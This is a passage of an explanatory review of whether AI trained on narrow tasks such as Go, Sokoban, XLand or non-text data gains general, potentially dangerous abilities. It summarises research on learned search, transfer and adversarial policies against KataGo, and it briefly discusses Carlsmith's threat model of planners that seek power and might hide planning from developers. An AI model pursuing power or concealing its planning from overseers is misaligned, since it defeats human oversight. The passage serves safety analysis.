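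Training can produce good performance by tuning fixed rules of thumb, or by building a search that works out what to do in each situation as it arises. Rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, where a short list of them gives perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when search should win. Suppose the environment contains N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training has a total effort T to spend. Building a search of strength x costs f(x), and training divides whatever is left among the N situations. The search, once built, applies in full to every situation. Training should then favour the x that maximises

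(T − f(x))/N + x

If each unit of search takes c units of training effort, this becomes T/N + x(1 − c/N), which increases with x only when N is greater than c. So if a unit of search takes 1,000 units of effort, search is worth building only when there are more than 1,000 distinct situations. With a single situation, the effort is better used on rules.

But a single task can contain a huge number of situations. Go has one objective and one set of rules, yet almost every game soon reaches positions that no program has met before. Hubinger and colleagues name Go, chess and shogi as games for which tuned rules alone do not scale. They suggest that a network that learned to play chess well without a programmed search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. On this argument, the solution premise could fail for a fixed task. How strongly the argument applies depends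 on N, the number of situations, which they admit is vague because one can divide the same environment more or less finely.

Pressure to compress could have the same effect even without variety. If a program has to get through one long maze, a list of every turn may be longer than a general procedure for solving mazes. A training method that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes from data as narrow as a single maze. But real training methods do not simply pick the shortest program, and a large network has plenty of room to store the turns. Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear how far realistic training favours systems that search.

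They also describe several pressures against learned search, and some of these apply to AlphaZero. Its programmed tree search already does much of the looking ahead, so the network has less to gain from learning to search. Limits on computing time favour ready-made rules over search. Training also changes the weights in small steps, each of which usually has to improve performance, and a search algorithm may be useless until most of it is in place. The argument therefore can't show whether a particular network has learned to search, though researchers have since found evidence of search inside some trained game agents.

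Even if the Go network searches, it may be able to plan only Go moves. A search needs a list of possible actions, a way to predict their results and a way to score them, and training would fit all three to Go. To reuse the search for a cyberattack, someone would have to replace each of them. The 2019 argument doesn't cover whether anything useful would remain, which falls under the transfer and adaptation premises. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about systems whose search procedures and objectives generalise to the real world. They suggest restricting training tasks as one way to make learned search less likely.

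Another difference between Go and text is that text is written by people, who often search for ways to get what they want. A system that learns to predict such text may need to represent that kind of reasoning, and might then reuse the same machinery for its own choices. This argument gives no reason to expect the same from a program that learns only from Go games against itself.

### Planning as a by-product of demanding tasks

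In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see how they could gain power over it. He argues that these abilities could arise as a by-product of training for a task that does not look like planning. For example, a sufficiently sophisticated system trained to predict text might come to make and execute plans internally, and its developers might be unable to tell.

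Carlsmith recognises that the strength of this argument depends on how much planning helps with the task. Planning ahead helps at Go, so a Go network might learn to plan its moves. But knowing about governments, companies or its own developers would not help it win more games against itself, so the by-product argument supports expecting at most a planner of Go moves. The argument is far stronger for predicting text, because many texts describe people's plans, and a reader who can follow a plan can better guess what comes next.

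Carlsmith also raises the main objection, which is that people have often argued that an AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and these arguments have a poor record. It was unclear whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, did any high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it. Self-driving cars managed with little understanding of the overall situation around them. This record should also make us cautious about any claim that a task is so hard that only a general planner could do it.

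He gives more weight to the possibility that developers will build planners because they are useful than to the possibility that planning will emerge as a by-product of training. People want AI to run experiments and sell products, and both require planning. He adds that the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one system with a broad understanding of the world and then fine-tune it for each task, as was done for the parcel company's chatbot.

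Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that training should produce understanding rather than memorised responses when a model has to be very accurate on many kinds of text at once. A model can predict many kinds of text fairly well using crude statistics of language, and it can predict a single kind, such as wedding announcements in *The New York Times*, very well by memorising what it has seen. Neither method works when it has to predict many kinds very well, because the statistics are too crude and there is too much to memorise. Training then pushes the model towards deeper principles, such as how causes lead to effects and how people think, which it can use in situations it has never met.

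On this account, a fixed task such as a game lacks one of the two necessary ingredients, even if the model plays very well. Cotra says that game programs such as AlphaStar arguably memorise large numbers of move sequences and tactics. In her main scenario, a company trains one model on a wide range of difficult tasks. She expects the company to include tasks designed to promote long-range planning, because it wants a model that can do scientific research.

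Cotra's account and the 2019 argument that Go might produce a learned search rely on different kinds of variety, so they need not conflict. Go has too many positions to memorise, which favours a procedure that can handle new ones. But it requires few kinds of knowledge, so nothing in it favours learning about human psychology or computer networks. A network trained on Go could therefore be general across Go positions and still be narrow in every way that matters for safety.

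Some single tasks present new obstacles and require many different skills to overcome them. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) give the example of science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the necessary steps in advance, and preparing a strategy for every possible obstacle would take far too much computation. They therefore argue that an AI doing this work must be able to work out strategies as it goes. It would also have to learn facts and skills that its original training did not include.

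Their argument applies to systems that succeed at such a task. It does not show that training on that task alone would produce one. "Cure cancer" is as short and fixed an objective as "win at Go", but a system that achieved it would need to plan over years, run experiments and acquire new skills. Much of that ability could also help someone make a biological weapon.

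## What game-playing agents learned and how far it carried over

The theoretical arguments suggest that training on a fixed game could produce a planner, though probably one that plans only moves in that game. Researchers have since looked for planning inside game agents and tested agents on tasks they had not trained on. The agents in these studies started from random weights and learned without a language model, so any general ability they had came from the game or the design of the network.

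### General algorithms, single-game networks

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. AlphaZero then reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours, according to Silver and colleagues.

MuZero also learned to play without being given the rules of the game, which AlphaZero's search depends on. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the network turns an image of the board or screen into an internal state and learns to predict the information the search needs about the steps ahead. Engineers still designed the search, but the model it searches through is learned. This allowed one algorithm to play both Atari video games and the three board games.

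The trained networks did not become more general. In 2021 DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* acknowledged that AlphaZero and the best-known agents for Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 had to start from scratch to learn another game. *Learning to Play* suggests that the structure of AlphaZero's networks may contain some element of general learning, since one design suited three games. But that structure was set before training, so it is part of the method rather than something a Go network learned.

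### Tool use in hide-and-seek

A board game offers little to learn beyond the game itself. OpenAI tried a simple objective in a richer setting. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned no reward for doing so.

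At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in, and 10 million games after that, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter, because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

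This matters for the data premise because the agents learned to use tools even though the reward depended only on who could see whom. Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem, so competition kept producing new tasks while the objective stayed the same. A developer judging what such training can teach has to consider what the environment makes possible and useful. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the researchers randomised the layout less.

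Baker and colleagues then tested how much of what the agents had learned carried over to five new tasks in the same world, with the same objects and controls. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, agents rewarded only for exploring, and untrained networks, trained all three on each task, and compared the results. This is close to the comparison that the adaptation premise calls for, although none of the tasks was dangerous.

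| New task | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order found by trial and error | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
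| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as fresh networks, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because building shelters was the hiders' main strategy. The researchers suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse separately. An impressive skill can therefore give almost no head start on a very similar task. This favours the transfer and adaptation premises, though the three small gains show that some learning did carry over.

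### Planning inside a Sokoban network

The complex behaviour of agents in hide-and-seek could come from planning or from a large stock of habits. Sokoban is better for telling the two apart. The player pushes boxes around a small maze onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on 250 million moves, with no programmed search and no model of the game supplied by its developers. They looked for a plan using probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect one kind of information in a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The predictions for all the squares together make up a plan.

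A probe powerful enough to solve Sokoban would find a plan whether or not the network had one. The researchers therefore used probes with only 160 parameters and compared them with probes that received the board instead of the network's activity. The probes that used the network's activity did far better, so the network had already computed much of what they needed to predict. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the plan grew more accurate as the network kept running. If the agent were only reacting to the board, its plan should not have improved while the board stayed the same.

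To test whether the plan influenced the agent's moves or was only a by-product, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added patterns to the network's activity that the probes associated with never stepping on the short route and with setting off along the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random patterns of similar strength. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked less reliably, in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random patterns.

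*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports strong evidence that a network of this type represents and uses a plan, but very limited evidence that it searches among alternative plans. The study found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for comparing their value.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 internal maps of the board, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan, such as the squares where a box will move right. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Wiping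 the stored contents of the 59 maps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

This result counts against a simple version of the solution premise, on which training on one task produces only stored responses. The network learned a procedure that works on levels it has never seen, but the procedure is specific to Sokoban. Its starting points are boxes and targets, its steps are moves to a neighbouring square, and its dead ends are walls. Hubinger and colleagues' theoretical argument left open whether a learned search could be separated from its task. In this network, the search and the knowledge of the game are in the same weights, so someone who wanted to plan a cyberattack with it would have to replace nearly all of it.

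Small changes to the weights can nevertheless extend the procedure within Sokoban. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. Someone with access to the weights can therefore sometimes make a system do more than its normal play suggests, which is a reason to examine the adaptation premise separately.

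Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have found something similar in a much stronger player, the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It learns in the same way as AlphaZero and also combines a network with a programmed search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched the search off and studied the network alone. The network processes each position only once to produce a move, yet it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

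The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version of it did not. Each has one winning line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network looks ahead, the square where that next move will land should affect its current choice. To test this, they changed a small detail of the board and copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original. Copying the activity for the next move's landing square lowered the odds of the right answer by enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the current move's landing square, would typically have reduced it only to about 37%.

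The researchers also traced one route by which the information travels. For each position, the network computes about 1.5 million numbers that link one square to another. Setting only the number that links the next move's square to the current move's square to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read off the best next move with 92% accuracy. The puzzles were hard ones that the network had solved, so these results establish that it can look ahead, but not how often it does.

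The same network can find the right move and still output a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move it would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the solutions involved giving up a piece. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

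A tester who watched only the moves would have recorded all 8,648 as beyond the network's ability. When researchers test the narrowness claim, then, a failed test is weaker evidence of a missing capability than it looks. The result is not evidence that Leela can plan anything except chess. Most of what the researchers found relates directly to the board, including parts of the network that follow the paths of knights, bishops and rooks.

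### Agents trained on very many games

DeepMind tried to get past the limit of one game per network by training one agent on many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world that can generate an enormous number of tasks. Each task combines a landscape, objects, sometimes other players, and a goal such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives the goal and a first-person view, and earns a reward for every moment the goal is met. It trained on 700,000 different games, while an automatic process kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

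The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had practised, and people could not have solved the rest either. A task counted even if the agent was rewarded at only one moment out of 900, so the figure measures the range of tasks in which the agent could do something useful, not how well it played.

Some of the agent's behavior was new. In one test, it had to reach an object on a higher floor with no ramp leading up, a situation that the training process could never generate. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues admit that the throwing may have been a habit of disturbing its surroundings when nothing else worked. The agent failed when a task needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms and stayed there, apparently because every place in its training worlds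 had a way out.

Further training made a large difference. On a set of tasks that the researchers had designed by hand, they compared the agent as it stood, the same agent after about 30 minutes of extra training on each task, and a fresh network with the same 30 minutes. As a share of the highest conceivable score, the results were at least:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh network, 30 minutes of training | 9% |
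| XLand agent, no extra training | 39% |
| XLand agent, 30 minutes of extra training | 77% |

In most of these tasks the fresh network earned nothing. One task required the agent to lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor. The XLand agent could not do this at first but did it consistently after the extra training. This matters for the adaptation premise because a test before that training would have shown that the agent lacked an ability it could gain with half an hour of training.

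Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) described AdA, a DeepMind agent that could adapt without any change to its weights. AdA trained in an expanded version of XLand, where objects could combine or vanish according to rules it often could not see. It attempted each task up to six times in a row. The world reset between attempts while the agent kept its memory, so training rewarded it for learning the rules early and using them later.

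With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the humans complained of delays in the controls. The team also trained networks on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks, and the larger pool gave better results on unfamiliar tasks. Because the networks were the same size, this is good evidence that variety in training contributes to generality. One task that people could solve but AdA could not required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happens in XLand.

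XLand's agents take a goal as an input and reach many different goals in one environment, so they resemble the agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues far more than AlphaZero does. They should therefore have learned a good deal about how XLand works. But that knowledge is of a world of coloured blocks, with the same physics and controls throughout, and neither team tested its agent outside XLand.

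### Failures after small changes

Most game agents trained on much less variety, and many failed on changes that people would barely notice. OpenAI's CoinRun (2018) and Procgen (2019), which automatically generate new levels of simple video games, made the problem easy to measure. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new levels of the same game, and closing the gap could take thousands of training levels. Before such tests, researchers had often scored agents on the levels they trained on, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned the game or memorised its levels.

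The problem persists in more recent work on drone racing, though varied training reduces it. Learned controllers can beat human champions on a track they have practised. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, tested such controllers on tracks they had not practised. Those trained on a single track completed 0.0% of the new ones. A controller trained on thousands of generated tracks completed 69.8%, or 60.8% when it steered from camera images. An earlier method for training across tracks completed 2.4%.

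The researchers also showed why the single-track controllers failed. They added a gate on the path one controller already flew. The controller didn't have to fly any differently, but it crashed shortly after passing through the gate. Another controller turned the wrong way on a new track because its training track had turned that way. Both had in effect memorised one flight, so the strongest form of the solution premise was correct here.

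After varied training, the general controller was on average only 14.52% slower on four well-known courses than controllers trained specially for each one. After extra training on a single course, it became at least as fast as a specialist, with only 23.19% as many training steps as the specialist needed. Varied training therefore also weakened the adaptation premise, although only for further drone racing. The study did not test obstacles, moving gates or very different kinds of track.

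Superhuman skill does not rule out this kind of failure. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by the AlphaZero method, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their best program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

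These opponents play so badly that amateurs beat them, but they beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs. KataGo therefore lacks a concept that any Go player can learn in minutes, even though it has played far more games than any person.

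The weakness proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training, but a retrained opponent still won 56% of games against this version when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new opponent beat it in 81% of games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move. Using a different type of network did not help either. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose a shared mistake.

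The Go results bear on the narrowness claim because they suggest that a system can be highly skilled without having learned general reasoning. If KataGo had learned a fully general way to judge which stones are safe, a ring of stones should not have defeated it. This fits Chollet's argument that training can produce skill without generality. The results are less reassuring about danger, because KataGo still beats nearly everyone who does not know the trick, and an attacker using a hacking system with a comparable blind spot could still break into most of its targets.

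### What breadth of training changed

The agents become easier to compare when they are arranged roughly from the narrowest training to the broadest.

| System | Training | Test | Result | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-track drone | One track | New tracks | Completed 0.0% | Solution, transfer |
| KataGo | One game, against itself | Opponents that set a trap | Lost 72% of games even with very deep search | Solution |
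| Leela's network | One game, against itself | Hard chess puzzles | Next move readable with 92% accuracy | Solution |
| Sokoban network | Many levels of one puzzle | Signs of a plan | Changing the plan changed the route in over 90% of cases | Solution |
| Hide-and-seek agents | One game with random layouts | Five new tasks in the same world | Small advantage on three | Transfer, adaptation |
| Varied-track drone | Thousands of tracks | New tracks | Completed 69.8% | Transfer, adaptation |
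| XLand agent | 700,000 games | New games in the same world | Some reward in 95% | Transfer, adaptation |
| AdA | Pool of 25 billion tasks | New tasks, several attempts | Improved on over 80% | Transfer, adaptation |

The measures differ too much to rank the systems, which also differ in size and design as well as in training. But the drone and AdA studies each compared narrower and broader training within a single simulator, and both found that broader training carried over better. In each study, the objective was much the same kind for both types of training. Knowing only that a drone is rewarded for flying through gates quickly is therefore not enough to tell whether it would complete a new track.

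The solution premise is true of the single-track drones, which memorised a flight. It is too strong for Leela and the Sokoban network, which learned to look ahead, though the mechanisms they use are still specific to one game. The argument that a Go network won't develop general dangerous capabilities therefore rests mostly on the data premise. The transfer premise supports it, since even agents with far broader training showed their new abilities only in worlds built from the same parts as their training worlds.

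That support is incomplete because none of these teams compared a game-trained network with a newly initialized one on a task such as attacking a simulated computer network. Baker and colleagues came closest with their five tests, and found small effects even between tasks that shared objects and controls. It would be surprising if training on Go helped more with hacking than training on hide-and-seek helped with building a shelter. But this is an inference from a few cases of transfer between similar tasks, and testing it directly would be inexpensive.

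The racing drone is the only example that casts doubt on the domain premise, because even a narrow controller that can fly fast through tight gaps in the real world could be useful in a weapon.

Newer game agents need a different analysis because many no longer start from random weights. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), for instance, follows instructions in video games it has not played before, but it is built on the company's Gemini model, which had already learned from large amounts of text and images. Meta's Diplomacy program CICERO and language models that developers train further on games also build on earlier training. When such a system copes with an unfamiliar game, much of its generality may come from that earlier training, so researchers need to compare it with the original model to tell how much the games added.

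## Transfer experiments that vary the breadth of the training data

Game agents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much their training data contributed. Language models are easier to compare because researchers can keep the same objective, predicting the next item in a sequence, and change only the data. They have trained networks on web text, program code, brackets and patterns of coloured cells, and measured how much training on one kind of data improves performance on another.

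### From product reviews to web pages

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character. Although the training used no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable, one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the writer liked the product. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews. The unit probably developed because a reviewer's opinion helps predict the rest of the review. For example, someone who starts by complaining about a blender is more likely to write "refund" later.

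OpenAI trained GPT-2 with much the same objective on far more varied text, then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as answering questions about a passage, summarising and translating. It did many of them badly. But it could translate French into English, though crudely, even though OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. A developer who relies on the data premise therefore has to know what is in the dataset, including what a filter missed.

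### Measuring transfer in characters of code

These examples show that models learn unplanned skills from broad text, but not how much that text helps with a given task. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights and trained only on Python, while others trained first on 24 billion characters of English text and then on Python.

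Suppose a model pretrained on English text is then trained on 1 million characters of Python, and it predicts new code as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch on 50 million. The English pretraining then helped as much as an additional 49 million characters of Python would have. Hernandez and colleagues call this quantity the effective data transferred, D_T. It measures the head start over a network trained from scratch, which is what matters for the adaptation premise.

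They found that when Python is scarce, a simple formula fits the results well:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of model weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The fitted values for transfer from English text to Python are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the data term is 300,000^0.18, or about 9.7, and the size term is 40,000,000^0.38, or about 774. Multiplying the two terms together and then by 19,000 gives roughly 142 million characters, about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case, so the formula's estimate is about half the measured value.

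With these exponents, D_T grows by a factor of 1.5 when there is ten times as much Python, and by a factor of 2.4 when the model is ten times larger. A developer who tests for transfer on a small model may therefore underestimate how much a larger model would transfer from the same data.

Pretraining data closer to Python transferred more. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. In the example above, pretraining on this mixture would be equivalent to about 545 million characters of Python, nearly four times as much as pretraining on text alone.

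Web text contains some Python, so the apparent transfer might be ordinary practice on Python. To check, the team added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Before any fine-tuning, pretraining on text had seemed to help larger models about as much as training on that amount of Python. The team expected the addition to double the effective data if stray Python explained the effect. The effective data rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer. The check is not decisive, because it also suggests that Python mixed with text helps as much as several times that amount of Python alone. A smaller amount of stray code could still account for part of the result.

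Pretraining can also hurt performance. When there was plenty of Python data, small models pretrained on text ended up worse than those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data a model trained from scratch would need to approach its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to get stuck in a state that suits text. They did not investigate whether better tuning would fix it.

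Their study had only one target, Python, and did not vary the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed both limits. Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, took 15 snapshots of a model with 2.8 billion weights at different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each on five datasets. The results fit a formula for the loss, L, which measures prediction error:

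L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no model could remove. A, α and β are fitted separately for each dataset. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets but not G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. G was 0.166 for recent mathematics papers and 2.570 for a made-up encyclopedia of people in a fictional universe. At f = 1,000, near the top of the range tested, unlimited pretraining would leave the loss about 0.11 above E for the papers and 1.10 above E for the encyclopedia.

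The encyclopedia is in ordinary English, so its large gap probably reflects its invented facts, which no amount of pretraining could supply. This fits Bengio's version of the data premise, in which an agent is safe because it lacks particular knowledge. But a small gap doesn't always mean that two datasets are alike. The genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.548, smaller than a statistics textbook's, and Barnett suggests that this is because the genome offers a language model little to learn. The study also covers only one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models would close the gaps.

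### Training on data without words

English and Python are both human products, and Python files contain English comments, so a stricter test of the data premise is to train a network on something with no human content. In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained a network on an artificial language with one structural rule, then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and measured how well it predicted that language. Later researchers call the first stage pre-pretraining.

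Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule, such as "a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black". A rule sets a cell's next colour for each of the eight possible patterns of the cell and its two neighbours, so there are 256 rules. Some lead to a blank row or a repeating pattern, some to apparent chaos, and a few to intricate structures in between.

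The researchers trained a separate network, with a design adapted from GPT-2, on each of many rules. They then froze everything except the input and output layers and trained those layers on puzzles inspired by Chollet's ARC and on predicting moves in chess games. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, but those trained on rules with more complex behaviour learned them faster. Those networks also predicted chess moves more accurately. Networks trained on some of the chaotic rules did poorly on the harder tasks, perhaps because those rules offered too little regularity to learn.

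Each of these networks could have succeeded in training by learning the eight-pattern rule and applying it to the latest row. But those trained on complex rules also attended to earlier rows, which the rule makes unnecessary. Training therefore may not find a very simple solution even when the task has one. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that exposure to complexity may be enough to create intelligence. Their experiments support only the much weaker conclusion that complex data can make a network easier to adapt to a few unrelated tasks.

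Training on brackets has a similar effect. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with a billion weights on artificial languages built from matching brackets. The model then reached the same loss on English as a model trained only on English, with 33% fewer training tokens in total.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, studied which skills networks learn from the output of simple algorithms. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, first on this data and then on test tasks. In one task, the network sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them. Training first on nested brackets, where the network has to remember which brackets are still open, raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%.

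The controls make this some of the best evidence of transfer from such data. Shuffling the order of symbols within the training sequences removed the benefit, so the data's structure mattered, not just its mix of symbols. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer also sharply reduced accuracy, so the benefit wasn't due to the weights being a convenient size.

Jiang and colleagues also kept some parts of a trained network and reset the rest. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier in the sequence, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The table gives accuracy on four tasks after training on either removing duplicates from a list or a cellular automaton.

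| What the network kept | Recall | Addition | Addition, digits reversed | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh network) | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Duplicate removal: whole network | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Duplicate removal: attention only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Automaton: whole network | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |
| Attention from duplicate removal, MLPs from automaton | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

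A tester who fine-tuned the whole duplicate-removal network on the recall task would have found almost no transfer, even though part of the network was useful for that task. Resetting the other layers made the transfer visible. Testing the adaptation premise by retraining the whole network can therefore miss a large advantage from earlier training.

The table also shows that transfer is selective. Training on duplicates improved sorting but made reversed addition much worse, and training on the automaton had the opposite effect. Even on such simple tasks, training produced no general gain in ability.

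### How much of the benefit survives in larger models

The gains become smaller and more disputed when the target is ordinary language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sequences of 12 by 12 grids whose cells had ten possible states. Each sequence followed a different rule, set by a small neural network with random weights. To predict the next grid, the model had to work out the rule from the preceding grids.

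A model with 1.6 billion weights was trained on 164 million tokens of this data and then on web text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 13.82, compared with 14.66 for a model without the extra stage. Replacing the data in the extra stage with the same amount of ordinary web text gave 14.69, so the extra training steps did not cause the improvement. Two methods that needed less compute, which set the starting weights by formula, barely improved a smaller model.

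The effect on reasoning was weaker. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, the success rate within four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the success rate on a single attempt did not improve.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested whether training first on interleaved brackets improves models with up to 7 billion weights. Across three smaller model sizes and four mixtures of pretraining data, this opening stage raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. An opening stage on ordinary text made little difference. Most of these results come from single training runs, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

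Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that benchmark gains came only from initial training tasks that improved the model's ability to find and repeat something from much earlier in a text. The gains did not consistently accompany better grammar, although earlier researchers had suggested that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar. Lee and colleagues had likewise found that resetting the attention layers removed most of the benefit of training on automata. Models trained on data without words seem to carry over a general method of looking things up in a sequence, which contains no knowledge about the world.

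The most sceptical study is *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues. They reproduced the automata result, with a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Then they made the starting values of the network's token representations much smaller. Both models improved, but the model without automata training improved more, and the gap closed. Lee and colleagues' controls had ruled out some explanations based on starting weights, but not this one.

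Stern and colleagues also asked whether training on artificial data justifies the computing it takes. When they held total computing fixed, artificial data never beat natural language on prediction, even when they had only 100 million tokens of real text and had to repeat them. When they used extra computing for the artificial data, it helped models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those that saw 1 billion. The models also gradually forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on text.

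These results do not directly contradict the benchmark gains, because Stern and colleagues trained smaller models and focused on prediction error. However, Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed, so it is unknown whether the gains at 7 billion weights would persist with different starting weights.

Training on data without words can teach a network something useful for other tasks, which matters more for the narrowness claim than whether pre-pretraining saves money. The data premise is therefore too strong if it means that a dataset without text, people or computers teaches nothing beyond the task. But the large gains were on toy problems, and the gains on language were modest and came only after the network had also trained on language. None of these experiments is evidence that a network trained only on automata, or only on Go, could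 plan a cyberattack.

### A skill that narrow training did not reach

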